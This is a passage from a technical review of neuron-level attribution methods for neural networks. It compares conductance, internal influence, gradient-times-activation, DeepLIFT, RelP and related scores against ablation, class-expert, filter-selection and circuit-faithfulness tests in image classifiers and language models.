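The four Inception correlations apparently describe different sets of filters, because each uses the ten filters per image that its own score ranked highest. The test also can't penalise a score for missing an important filter, since only its top ten were removed. And correlation ignores scale, so a score that always predicts twice the true effect would still get a correlation of 1.

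In a second experiment, Dhamdhere and colleagues removed several filters together. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of 5,484, was enough to change Inception's prediction. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten removals, and the maximum was 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only five images.

This is strong evidence that conductance identifies filters that matter and that internal influence, used this way, mostly does not. One probable reason is that a filter's influence sums the gradients at all its positions, including those where it is inactive, and removing an inactive unit has no effect even if its gradient is large. But the paper gives no removal counts for gradient times activation, so the experiment does not show that conductance identifies better filters than this simpler score.

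Internal influence omits two factors in the conductance formula: the distance of each input from its baseline and the unit's sensitivity to that input. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the negative correlation in the sentiment network to the first omission, since the network's word embeddings are mostly negative. This can't be the whole explanation, because switching a filter off changes its activation from its current value to zero, and after a ReLU that value is never negative, whatever the signs of the embeddings.

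Differences in the scale of the activations may also contribute. Suppose that three filters have activations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and that the output depends on them linearly with gradients of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Removing each filter lowers the output by 1, 0.5 and 0.1. The filter with the largest gradient has the smallest effect, and the correlation between gradient and effect is −0.99, even though all the activations and gradients are positive.

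### Is the test unfair to conductance?

Gradient times activation does well because it is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting a unit to zero. Conductance instead estimates the part of the output's change that came through the filter as the image brightened from black.

Dhamdhere and colleagues expected this result and discounted it. They argue that removing filters one by one is much like computing a discrete gradient, so the test artificially favours gradient times activation. They still consider the test useful for separating conductance and gradient times activation from the two weaker scores.

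The test does not measure what conductance is for, but a high correlation was not guaranteed. Switching a filter off is a large change, and the paper's toy examples were meant to show that estimating the effect of a large change from the gradient at one point can be badly wrong. A correlation of 0.92 suggests that such errors were uncommon among the filters tested.

The objection applies more strongly to internal influence, which is a rate and was never meant to estimate the effect of a removal, so if the test is unfair to conductance, it is unfair to internal influence too. The test is fair for someone who wants to know what will happen when they delete one filter, and the simpler score is the better choice for that purpose.

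Dhamdhere and colleagues left both ablation studies out of the ICLR 2019 version, so its readers would not learn that a score requiring a single backward pass had predicted the effect of removing a unit better than conductance did. That version supports conductance with axioms, qualitative examples and feature-selection tests, in which conductance usually came first.

### Resetting neurons to a reference

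Shrikumar and colleagues ran a modified test on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They reset neurons to their activations on an all-black image instead of setting them to zero. Conductance uses the same image as its baseline, so this removes the mismatch between the score's baseline and the ablation.

They also reset neurons in groups. For each image, they took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations were furthest from the reference, reset them together, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores. The error is the absolute difference between the two, averaged over images.

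| Score | Error, first convolutional layer | Error, second convolutional layer | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 s |
| Gradient times difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 13.8 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 13.7 s |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15.3 s |

The errors are in units of the network's output, so they are mainly useful for comparing the methods with each other. Conductance was no more accurate than gradient times difference from reference and took about 40 to 80 times as long. Shrikumar and colleagues note that better batching would speed it up, since their code processed the path for one image at a time. Faster code would not have made conductance more accurate in this test, however.

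The errors are probably nearly identical because the gradients barely change along the path from a black image to the input. This path only changes the image's brightness. In a ReLU network without bias terms, halving the brightness halves every activation and leaves every gradient unchanged, so the average gradient along the path equals the gradient at the input. Conductance, gradient times difference from reference and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule would then all give the same scores. Real networks have biases, but if these are small compared with the signals, the three methods will still nearly agree.

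Conductance and gradient times activation gave noticeably different results on Inception, so biases and other layers evidently matter more there. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from MNIST, and they recommend against the single-gradient score in most cases because of saturation.

DeepLIFT's default rules reduced the error by 43% in the second layer and by 8% in the first. The defaults differ from the Rescale version only in using the RevealCancel rule in the fully connected layers, so the improvement must come from that rule. RevealCancel separates the positive and negative inputs to a nonlinearity, measures the effect of each group with and without the other present, and averages the two results.

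For example, let the output be max(0, p − q), with p = 1 and q = 2 at the input and both zero at the reference. The output is 0 along the whole straight path from the reference to the input, so conductance, the single-gradient score and the Rescale rule all give p and q scores of zero. But removing q would raise the output to 1. RevealCancel gives p a score of 0.5 and q a score of −0.5. Removing p changes nothing, so these scores don't exactly match the effects of single removals either, but they do show that q lowers the output.

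### Why the choice of output matters

Both studies measured class scores before the softmax. Shrikumar and colleagues also subtracted the average over all classes, because a neuron that raises every class score equally does not affect the final probabilities.

Using scores from before the softmax removes much of the saturation that path methods are meant to handle, but conductance would not necessarily have predicted the effects best if the comparison had used probabilities. Suppose a network has two classes and the first scores 10 points higher than the second. One unit contributes 4 of those 10 points, the score difference is 0 at the baseline, and all units rise in proportion along the path. The table compares the effect of removing that unit with the two estimates.

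| | Difference in class scores | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|
| Actual drop when the unit is removed | 4 | 0.0024 |
| Gradient times activation | 4 | 0.00018 |
| Conductance | 4 | 0.20 |

Both estimates are exact for the class scores. For the probability, gradient times activation is too low by a factor of about 13, and conductance is too high by a factor of about 80. The probability is so close to 1 that removing one unit barely changes it, but conductance assigns the unit 40% of the whole rise from 0.5 to almost 1. Removing every unit would lower the probability by 0.5. The conductances add up to this drop, while the gradient times activation scores add up to only 0.0005.

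### Removing a thousand filters at once

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) ran a much larger test in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They removed random groups of units from three image classifiers and checked how well the sum of the attribution scores predicted the resulting output. The output was the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. One classifier was ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 22,720 filters, so removing 5% of them means removing 1,136 at once.

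Shah and colleagues report that conductance and internal influence both correlated weakly with the true effects on all three networks. On ResNet-50, the best existing method, which removes each filter separately and adds up the measured effects, had a correlation of 0.34. Their method, COAR, reached 0.65. It removes many random groups of filters, records the output each time, and fits a linear regression that gives each filter a coefficient.

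COAR has a large advantage because it is fitted to the same kind of removal used to test it. It also takes far more computation. It used 100,000 random removals for ResNet-50, although the COAR paper says that two to five times fewer would reduce its accuracy only slightly.

The 0.34 is more informative for judging neuron scores. A score that predicted every single-filter ablation perfectly would also get 0.34 on this test, because it would consist of the same numbers. A score that predicts single removals well may therefore still predict the removal of large groups poorly, because filters that could have compensated for each other are removed together.

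The test also adds up conductance scores from 49 convolutional layers, which the definition of conductance doesn't support. Conductance divides a change in output among the units of one layer, and a signal passes through many layers, so the sum counts the same contribution repeatedly. ResNet-50 also normalises the result of each convolution, so setting a filter's weights to zero usually leaves a constant that is neither zero nor the filter's activation on a black image. The low correlations are a good reason not to use conductance to predict the effect of large removals, but they don't contradict the 0.79 for single filters in Inception.

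### Single removals in language models

Recent tests on language models mostly evaluate the single-gradient scores rather than conductance. The tests most similar to the 2018 study use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of thousands of features, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can switch off a latent and estimate the effect from a gradient, just as they can with a neuron.

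Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested how well scores predict the effect of removing a latent, using four pairs of models and autoencoders, in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91 to 97% of cases. A linear probe, which predicts the output from the latent's activation across many prompts, was right in 17 to 35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens.

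In one example from Guo and colleagues, the language model Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked one latent first for this kind of task, but switching that latent off barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. Estimates from a single backward pass were close to both changes. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it is only an illustration, but it fits the poor correlation for activation in the 2018 study. A unit's behavior on ordinary inputs poorly predicts what happens when someone changes the unit.

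The sign of an effect is easier to predict than its size. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of replacing connections between a language model's components. The agreement was weak (R² = 0.27), and the paper concludes that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. As the replacement of the most extreme connection went from partial to complete, the effect grew more slowly than its initial slope implied.

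Agreement also varies greatly between models, so a good result on one network is not enough reason to trust the same score on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with exact replacement for whole layers in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero.

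A few components may cause most of the error in the scores. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the gradient estimate's total error on GPT-2. Such concentrated errors would help explain why the scores closely match the measured effects in one network and barely match them in another. If the worst components can be identified, measuring their effects exactly might correct much of the error with little extra computation.

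The *AtP* paper similarly recommends ranking the units by the gradient estimate and then replacing the highest-ranked ones exactly. Replacing every neuron exactly is impractical in a large model. The language model Chinchilla 70B, for example, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

This catches units that the gradient overrates, but not those it underrates, because underrated units never reach the top of the list. Two of the worst misses among neurons in Pythia-12B had direct effects on the output about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, because effects through later layers cancelled most of the direct effects. To find such units, the paper repeats the backward pass with the gradient through a different layer removed each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It also replaces random groups of low-ranked units to estimate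 how large any effects it still misses could be.

### Whether ablation gives the right answer

All these comparisons treat the measured effect of removing a unit as the correct answer. But a removal can damage a network simply by putting it into a state it never normally reaches. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tries to separate this damage from the loss of the information that the removed component carried. It replaces the component's activation with the constant that harms the model's performance least.

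On standard language tasks, zero ablation, mean ablation and replacement with activations from other inputs typically had much larger effects than this minimum. The paper concludes that these methods mostly measure disruption and poorly estimate how much information a component provides.

For a neuron that is nearly constant, like the earlier one whose activation is always close to 2, gradient times activation may perfectly predict the effect of zero ablation. But both the score and the ablation effect would still overestimate how much the neuron helps distinguish one input from another.

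## Whether neuron scores reveal more than input saliency

Predicting the effect of an ablation is useful to someone who wants to change a network. But a saliency map can already help explain a prediction, so for that purpose a neuron score is worth the extra work only if it reveals something the map doesn't. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that saliency maps show which parts of an image mattered, but not how the network encodes those parts or what later layers do with them.

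A small example shows what could be missing. Let x₁ be 1 if a review contains "not" and x₂ be 1 if it contains "good", and let the sentiment score be

$$F = x_2 - 2\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

"Good" alone scores 1, "not" alone scores 0 and "not good" scores −1. For "not good", with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes −1 to "not" and 0 to "good", so the map suggests that "good" had no effect.

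Suppose the network has two hidden units, g = x₂ and n = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), so that F = g − 2n. Their conductances are 1 and −2. The conductance of n splits into −1 for each word, so "good" raised the score by 1 through g and lowered it by 1 through n. These effects cancel in the input map, but the neuron scores show them separately.

A second network could compute exactly the same function in the form 2 − 2a − b − 2m, with a = x₁, b = x₂ and m = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). Its Integrated Gradients map is identical, but its conductances are −2, −1 and 2, and it has no unit that is active only for "not good". Conductance therefore distinguishes two networks that Integrated Gradients on the inputs cannot. However, we can call n a negation unit here only because we know its formula, whereas in a trained network we would have to find out what the unit does.

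### Removing pixels and removing units

Leino and colleagues claim that explanations based on hidden units apply to a whole class of images, while a saliency map applies to one image. They tested this on VGG16, a convolutional image classifier, with images from five randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They removed features in order of influence and tracked the output for the predicted class. The features were either input pixels, ranked by Integrated Gradients, or the 4,096 units of the first fully connected layer, ranked by internal influence and removed by setting them to zero.

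Hidden units and pixels were each ranked twice, once for every image separately and once by their average score over the class. When hidden units were removed in ranked order, the output fell almost equally fast with either ranking. For pixels, the class average worked noticeably worse than the individual rankings. The output also fell faster when units were removed than when pixels were.

Variation in object position can explain the result for pixels. Suppose an object is equally likely to appear at any of ten positions, and one late unit responds to it wherever it is. The pixel ranking for a single image puts the object's position first, so removing the top position removes the object. Averaged over the class, all ten positions get the same score, and removing one removes the object in only a tenth of the images. The late unit ranks first both for a single image and for the class. This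 supports the claim about generalisation, but the unit's response doesn't show where the object is, which is what many people use a saliency map to find.

The small gap for hidden units also results partly from the method. In a classifier, each class score before the softmax is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so the gradient at a unit is its weight. Ranking these units by the gradient of one class score would therefore give the same order for every image. The layer that Leino and colleagues used has only one more hidden layer above it, and the gradients of the class scores there vary between images only through which units in that next layer are active. Images of the same class probably activate many of the same units.

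But the drop in output is not guaranteed. Setting an inactive unit to zero has no effect, so a class-average ranking can only work well if the top-ranked units are active in most images of the class. The drop is therefore reasonable evidence that the network uses some of the same late units across a class. The test might well give a different result for individual units in an early convolutional layer, since each covers one small patch of the picture, much as a pixel does.

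The faster fall for units than for pixels is harder to interpret. Removing 1% means removing about 500 of the pixels in VGG16's 224 by 224 input but only 41 units. Neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, and a photograph with 500 scattered dots is still easy to recognise. For a ReLU unit, zero is a normal value that usually means the unit has detected nothing, while scattered zeros in a photograph make a kind of noise that may never have appeared in the network's training data. This noise could lower the output even if the removed pixels carried no information, so the difference could be biased in either direction.

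The two conditions also use different scores, Integrated Gradients for pixels and an average gradient for units. A cleaner comparison would use the same score for both. These problems matter less for the gap between individual and average rankings, because that comparison keeps the features and the intervention the same.

### Class experts

If a few units matter consistently for a class, the network should still recognise the class when only those units are kept. Leino and colleagues tested this on the same layer. They kept the units with the most positive and most negative influence on the class score and set all the others to zero. They then used the resulting network as a yes-or-no classifier for that class, which they call an expert.

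The table shows recall, the share of the class's images that the classifier recognises. Precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, was 1.0 in every case.

| Class | Full network | Units chosen by influence | Units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
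| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

The network presumably improves when it loses most of a layer because many of the discarded units support the other 999 of the 1,000 classes that the full network must choose among. Perfect precision shows that the experts do not simply assign every input to the class.

As few as 1% of the units were enough to match the full network. Experts built from the most active units needed at least half of the layer to match it, and had zero recall with only 1%. This agrees with the finding in Inception that activation correlates poorly with the effects of ablation.

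The improvement over the full network is probably too optimistic, though. Leino and colleagues chose the number of positive and negative units by trying many combinations and keeping the one with the best recall. Their published grid for one class has 156 combinations, and they mention no separate set of images for making the choice. The grid reports F1, a single number that combines precision and recall:

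| Units kept | F1 |
|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 0.69 |
| 16 positive | 0.76 |
| 512 positive | 0.65 |
| 64 positive and 64 negative | 0.91 |
| 512 positive and 512 negative | 0.94 |
| 16 positive and 512 negative | 0 |

The result therefore depends heavily on choosing the right numbers of units, and simply keeping the top 512 positive units would do worse than using the full network. The comparison with activation is more reliable, because the activation experts in the table are also the best that the search found. The experiment doesn't compare internal influence with gradient times activation or conductance, so it shows that gradients contain useful information that activations lack, but not that internal influence is the best way to use it.

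A much larger test covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) calculated a form of Integrated Gradients for the hidden filters of ResNet-50 on 50,000 images. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to find "modes", groups of filters that tend to contribute together. For each class, they took the mode that correlated best with the class label and either removed its main filters or kept only those.

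For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the filters greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected filters left a network that could recognise almost no other class. Across classes, modes built from contributions worked better than modes built the same way from activations, and needed fewer filters to eliminate a class.

This extends the result for class experts to a deeper network and far more classes. The effects are again somewhat optimistic, because Melander and colleagues matched modes to classes on the ImageNet validation images and sampled their test images from the same set. Ablation also worked less well on a vision transformer, where they treated each token as a position in the image. They say this may not be the best way to combine scores across tokens.

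### Selecting filters for a new classifier

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested generalisation differently. They reasoned that if a filter is consistently important for a class, its activation should help recognise new images of that class. They took five ImageNet labels at a time, with about 30 images per label for choosing filters and 20 for testing. They added up each filter's scores over the training images of each label, kept the k filters with the highest totals for any label, and trained a linear classifier on those filters alone.

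They did this for four sets of labels: five breeds of dog, five kinds of water vessel and two random sets. They also ran a similar test on a text network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need (a number, a date, yes/no, a string or a list). They used 2,265 questions to choose the filters and 566 to test the classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Score | Images, 5 filters | 10 | 20 | Questions, 5 filters | 10 | 20 |
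|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 60.45 | 54.17 | 84.89 | 92.09 |
| Internal influence on the line | 48.50 | 62.23 | 72.50 | 80.58 | 85.24 | 91.45 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 84.39 | 73.16 | 90.40 | 91.38 |
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 87.79 | 86.58 | 91.45 | 93.64 |

Conductance comes first in every column, and its lead is largest when the classifier can use only five filters. With 20 filters, it leads gradient times activation on images by 3.4 points, which is about a dozen images across the four small test sets. On questions, also with 20 filters, it leads activation by about nine questions out of 566.

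Results also varied widely between label sets, which the averages don't show. With five filters, conductance reached 88.10% on a random set (matchstick, meerkat, ruffed grouse, cheeseburger and toaster) but only 48.78% on water vessels. With 15 filters on water vessels, internal influence scored slightly higher than conductance, at 71.95% to 70.73%. Those percentages are consistent with a test set of 82 images, in which case the two methods differ by one image.

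Part of conductance's lead on images may come from how filters in different layers were compared. The study considered nine layers of Inception. Conductance is on the same scale in all of them because each layer's scores add up to the same change in output, but activation has no common scale. An early filter in this network has 784 positions and a late one has 49, so summing activations over positions and ranking all layers together would give early filters a large advantage, even if they carry little information about the class. The text network has only one convolutional layer, and there activation was only slightly behind conductance once the classifier had 20 filters. The paper doesn't describe the ranking in enough detail to confirm this explanation.

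A more basic problem is that a classifier trained on a unit's activation tests what information the unit contains, not whether the network uses it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that the neurons most useful to a classifier can differ from those that most affect the model's output. They ranked the 768 values, or neurons, in a language model's word representations by their relevance to properties such as tense or gender. One method ranked neurons by how much their average value differed between, say, masculine and feminine words. It usually did worse than two other methods when they trained classifiers on the top-ranked neurons, but it was the best of the three in most cases when they changed the neurons inside the model. Shifting its top 50 neurons for Spanish gender made the model predict the same word with the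 wrong gender 37% of the time.

They also found that a good classifier with a deliberately bad ranking sometimes beat a weaker classifier with a good ranking. This second problem is less serious for Dhamdhere and colleagues because they used the same kind of classifier for every score.

The filter test can be biased in both directions because a filter can contain information that the network doesn't use, and filters that the network does use can contain the same information. A filter that detects cheeseburgers perfectly but has outgoing weights of zero would be an excellent feature for the new classifier, although it has no effect on the network's output. If the network uses two identical filters equally, a good importance score should rank both highly, but the second adds nothing to the classifier, so the test penalises the correct ranking. Single ablations at least measure an effect on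 the network itself, and gradient times activation predicted those effects better than conductance did.

The two network tests compare neuron scores with each other, not with saliency maps. They show that a score computed on some examples can identify units that carry information about new examples.

### Sports cars and convertibles

Leino and colleagues also propose using hidden units to compare two classes. They subtracted VGG16's output for "convertible" from its output for "sports car" and looked for the filter in a middle layer with the most influence on the difference. To see what the filter responded to, they measured each pixel's influence on it and scaled the pixel's brightness accordingly. The car's roof stood out in most of their nine example images. When they explained one photograph using the "sports car" output alone, the top two units corresponded to a wheel and the side of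 the car, which a convertible also has.

The roof is a sensible answer, but comparing "sports car" with "convertible" doesn't require hidden units. Gradients are additive, so a saliency map for the difference between their scores is the map for "sports car" minus the map for "convertible". *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) uses this kind of comparison to explain why a language model fills a gap with "is" instead of "are", and the comparison works for input words as well as internal units.

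Using hidden units makes it possible to separate the parts of the explanation, so that the roof and the wheels appear in different pictures. Leino and colleagues argue that this locates the relevant features better than an ordinary saliency map, but they judged this by eye. They also set their comparative picture beside a saliency map for one class, although a comparative saliency map would have been the natural alternative. They didn't paint over the roofs or remove the filter to see whether the preference for "sports car" disappeared.

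### Filters for glare, red and negation

A hidden unit can also link seemingly unrelated predictions. Dhamdhere and colleagues found an early Inception filter that had high conductance for both a chain-link fence and a camera and picked out glare in each. A filter in a later layer picked out red regions in a traffic light and a carpenter's kit. Separate saliency maps might mark the shiny parts of the fence and the camera, but they couldn't show that the same filter was involved in both predictions.

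Two filters from the selection test are slightly stronger examples. One, which conductance had selected for meerkats, also scored highly for titi monkeys and seemed to respond to the eyes. Another, selected for cheeseburgers, also scored highly for bagels and seemed to respond to the bread-like surface. These images came from outside the set used to select the filters, so the selection alone does not explain the similarity, but the evidence still comes from inspecting a few images by eye.

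Dhamdhere and colleagues went further in their work on negation. They started with the sentence "this is not good" and found three filters in their sentiment network with high conductance for the words "not good". They then ran about 4,000 sentences through the network and collected those for which any of the three had high conductance. Many contained negation or words that weaken a claim, but some were what they call "stray errors". When they repeated this with "not bad", they found a different set of filters, which seemed more focused on negation. They conclude that the network has filters dedicated to negation.

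Searching 4,000 sentences is a better check than looking at two photographs, because it could reveal that the filters also respond to things other than negation. But the paper doesn't report how many of the collected sentences contained no negation, or how many negated sentences the filters missed. It also doesn't test whether the model would classify "this is not good" as positive if the filters were removed.

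The fact that "not good" and "not bad" involve different filters could also mean that each filter has learned a common phrase rather than negation in general, since a filter covers three to six words at once. Testing phrases such as "not enjoyable" would help to distinguish the two possibilities, because a filter that had only memorised "not good" would fail on them.

The first version of the paper also reports that, over roughly 4,000 sentences, almost all of the layer's 256 filters had either mostly positive or mostly negative conductance. This measurement is systematic and doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the filters. A saliency map could not have shown this pattern, because it scores words without linking them to particular filters.

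### From importance to meaning

Dhamdhere and colleagues say their claims are about importance, not interpretability, although they expect people to use conductance mainly to interpret what neurons do. These are separate questions, since the class experts show that certain units matter for recognising a chainsaw without anyone needing to know what those units detect.

The usual way to interpret a unit is to collect inputs on which it scores highly and map the pixels that act through it. This map is itself an input attribution, so it has the same weaknesses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that different attribution methods can give quite different maps for the same prediction, and that some methods are insensitive to the model's parameters.

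High-scoring inputs alone are also not enough to identify what a filter detects. Two photographs with red regions fit a filter for red, but they also fit a filter for any strong colour. Telling these apart would require looking at blue and yellow objects, including those on which the filter scores low. Melander and colleagues face the same difficulty when they draw separate maps for different modes. Two modes associated with violins seem to pick out features such as shiny wood and hands, even in images of other classes, but these names come from looking at a handful of examples.

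*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) states this limit more clearly than most papers. It maps what selected units detect in networks that take DNA sequences as input, but calls the maps descriptive and claims no control over their error rate, because they cover only the selected units and the inputs with the highest relevance.

Checking a label like "glare" would take two experiments. To test whether the filter represents glare, one could add or remove glare in a photograph, keep everything else the same, and see whether the filter's activation changes. To test whether the filter matters, one could ablate it on photographs with glare and see whether the prediction changes. Automatically written labels for neurons in language models need the same kind of testing.

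Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest that people could eventually label every filter in Inception by hand and use conductance to write explanations in plain language, such as one that attributes a fifth of a prediction to glare. Conductance would supply the fraction, but a person would choose the label "glare" after looking at photographs. Even if the fraction is exact, the explanation is wrong if the filter detects bright edges instead.

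## Tests on language model circuits

People also use neuron scores to find the part of a network that produces a given behaviour. Circuit tests check how well a score does this. Researchers keep the units with the highest scores, ablate everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour is left.

### Keeping only the top-ranked units

To run the test, researchers score every unit on a set of training examples, average each unit's scores, and keep the k units with the highest averages as the circuit. They then ablate all the other units of the same kind on new examples and measure the output. They repeat this for different values of k to see how large the circuit has to be.

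In their work on circuits of neurons, Arora and colleagues use two measures. Write m(M) for the average quantity of interest in the full model, m(C) for its average with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and m(∅) for its average with all the units ablated. The first measure is faithfulness:

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

The second measure applies the same formula after ablating the circuit and keeping all the other units. Arora and colleagues call this completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The measure is unrelated to the completeness axiom, so "circuit completeness" is a clearer name.

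The small network from the earlier sections shows why both measures are useful. At the input, h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and F = min(h₁ + h₂, 1) = 1. Keeping h₁ and setting h₂ to zero leaves F at 1, so the circuit {h₁} has a faithfulness of 1. But h₂ can also produce this output without h₁. Setting h₁ to zero and keeping h₂ leaves F at 1, so {h₁} also has a circuit completeness of 1, which is the worst result.

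The test uses only the order of the scores. Conductance, the mean gradient times change, and Integrated Gradients (IG) on a straight line in the layer give different scores to the neurons in this network, but all three rank h₁ first, so they get identical results. A circuit test therefore can't show whether a score correctly measures the size of a contribution.

Faithfulness can also be greater than 1. Suppose F = h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.5. The full network outputs 0.5, but keeping only h₁ gives an output of 1, so the faithfulness is 2. A circuit that leaves out units that lower an answer's score can give that answer a higher score than the full model does.

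### Versions of Integrated Gradients for internal units

The original IG paper didn't apply the method to internal units, and several versions have appeared since. Arora and colleagues compare three of them in an appendix. The baseline x′ in these methods is usually a paired sentence.

| Version | What moves between x′ and x | What stays fixed | How the unit's change enters the score |
|---|---|---|---|
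| Interpolated inputs (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) | The input embeddings, and therefore every unit above them | The total change used for the unit | Average gradient times total change |
| Interpolated activations (Marks and colleagues, 2025) | The activation of the unit itself | The input, which is always the original sentence | Average gradient times total change |
| Conductance | The input embeddings, and therefore every unit above them | Only the two endpoints | Each small change times the gradient at that point |

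The first version, mean gradient times change, is usually called EAP-IG because Hanna and colleagues developed it for edge attribution patching, which scores connections between components. Arora and colleagues call its path integral "misspecified", but accept that it approximates conductance reasonably well if the unit changes at a fairly steady rate.

They call conductance arguably the most principled of the three, but note that recent benchmarks of gradient methods don't use it. Their own main experiments use the version with interpolated activations.

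### Subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues ran their main tests on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, using a benchmark of incomplete sentences. The model has to choose a verb that agrees with the subject, so "The secretaries near the cars" should be followed by "have", not "has". For each of the four sentence templates, they scored units on 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs.

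The first comparison was between MLP activations and MLP outputs as the units of a circuit. Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller. The activations' scores were more spread out and had more extreme values, so a few top units accounted for more of the total. The highest-scoring activations came from layers throughout the model, whereas the highest-scoring outputs were almost all in the last two layers.

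The second comparison was with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which many researchers prefer to neurons because they expect a single neuron to take part in many unrelated computations. With IG, a circuit needed somewhat more neurons than SAE features to do equally well. This gap closed when Arora and colleagues replaced IG with RelP, a method that changes how gradients pass through the network. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness. RelP also needs only one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of IG.

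The same pattern appeared in tests that used no paired sentences and took zero as the baseline. On two Gemma 2 models from Google, MLP activations again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and came close to SAE features.

Two hundred neurons is a tiny fraction of the model's MLP neurons, which number about 459,000 for each token. But the test ablates only MLP neurons, so the 200 are enough to choose the verb only with the help of all the model's attention heads. The result also concerns the number of units, and a small circuit of neurons could still be harder to understand than a larger circuit of SAE features.

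The neurons chosen for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" are sensible ones. On the subject noun, Arora and colleagues found mostly middle-layer neurons that respond to the noun's number. On the last word, they found final-layer neurons that relate to the number of the upcoming verb. One neuron in layer 17 is active on plural nouns in several languages.

The automatic descriptions of these neurons were less helpful. The description of the highest-scoring neuron on the subject noun mentioned "podem", a Portuguese verb form meaning "they can", and "direct references to objects". After reading examples, the researchers concluded that the neuron's activation becomes negative on plural subjects in English. A score can therefore identify a relevant neuron even when its description does little to explain why it is relevant.

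RelP can also score the connections between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues kept only the strongest connections and reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 of them. Blocking gradients through the MLP layers in between worked best. Each connection's score then covered only the direct effect of one neuron on another, and left out effects that pass through other neurons, which have connections of their own.

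### How RelP works

RelP runs the model normally and records all the activations. On the backward pass, it treats certain quantities as constants, which is called freezing them. It then multiplies each unit's gradient by the unit's change in activation. In a model like Llama, RelP makes four changes to the backward pass:

1. RelP freezes the root mean square by which each block divides a token's vector.
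2. The MLP uses a smooth relative of the ReLU called SiLU, which is x·σ(x), where σ rises from 0 to 1. RelP freezes σ(x).
3. RelP freezes the weights that each attention head gives to earlier tokens.
4. The MLP multiplies two numbers together to get each activation. RelP halves the gradient that passes through this multiplication.

The first change freezes the normalisation's divisor, so that gradients times inputs add up to the output. With ordinary gradients, they add up to about zero, however much the output depends on the token's vector. This is because doubling the vector also doubles its root mean square, which leaves the normalised vector the same (apart from the effect of a tiny constant).

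The second change deals with a kind of saturation. SiLU has its minimum near x = −1.28, where the output is −0.28 and the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of zero. RelP instead uses the frozen value σ(−1.28) = 0.22 as the slope, which gives x a score of 0.22 × −1.28 = −0.28, the full output. The value 0.22 is the slope of a straight line from the origin to that point on the curve, and it is also the multiplier that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule would use with a reference of zero.

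The fourth change is the half rule. Suppose the two numbers are g = 2x and u = 3x, with x = 1. The MLP activation is σ(g)·g·u. With σ(2) = 0.88 frozen, this is 0.88 × 6x², or 5.3. The gradient is 0.88 × 12x, so gradient times input is 10.6, twice the activation. This happens because the output depends on x through both g and u, and each is credited with the whole product. Halving the gradient brings the score back to 5.3.

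With these four changes, RelP satisfies the completeness axiom without integrating along a path. Arora and colleagues prove this for a zero baseline. When the baseline is a paired sentence, the scores may not add up to the difference between the two outputs, because all the frozen values come from the original sentence.

Because RelP freezes the attention weights, it misses any effect a neuron has by changing which tokens a later head attends to. This evidently did little harm in the agreement tests, but it could be serious for behaviours that depend on finding the right earlier word.

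### From Dallas to Austin

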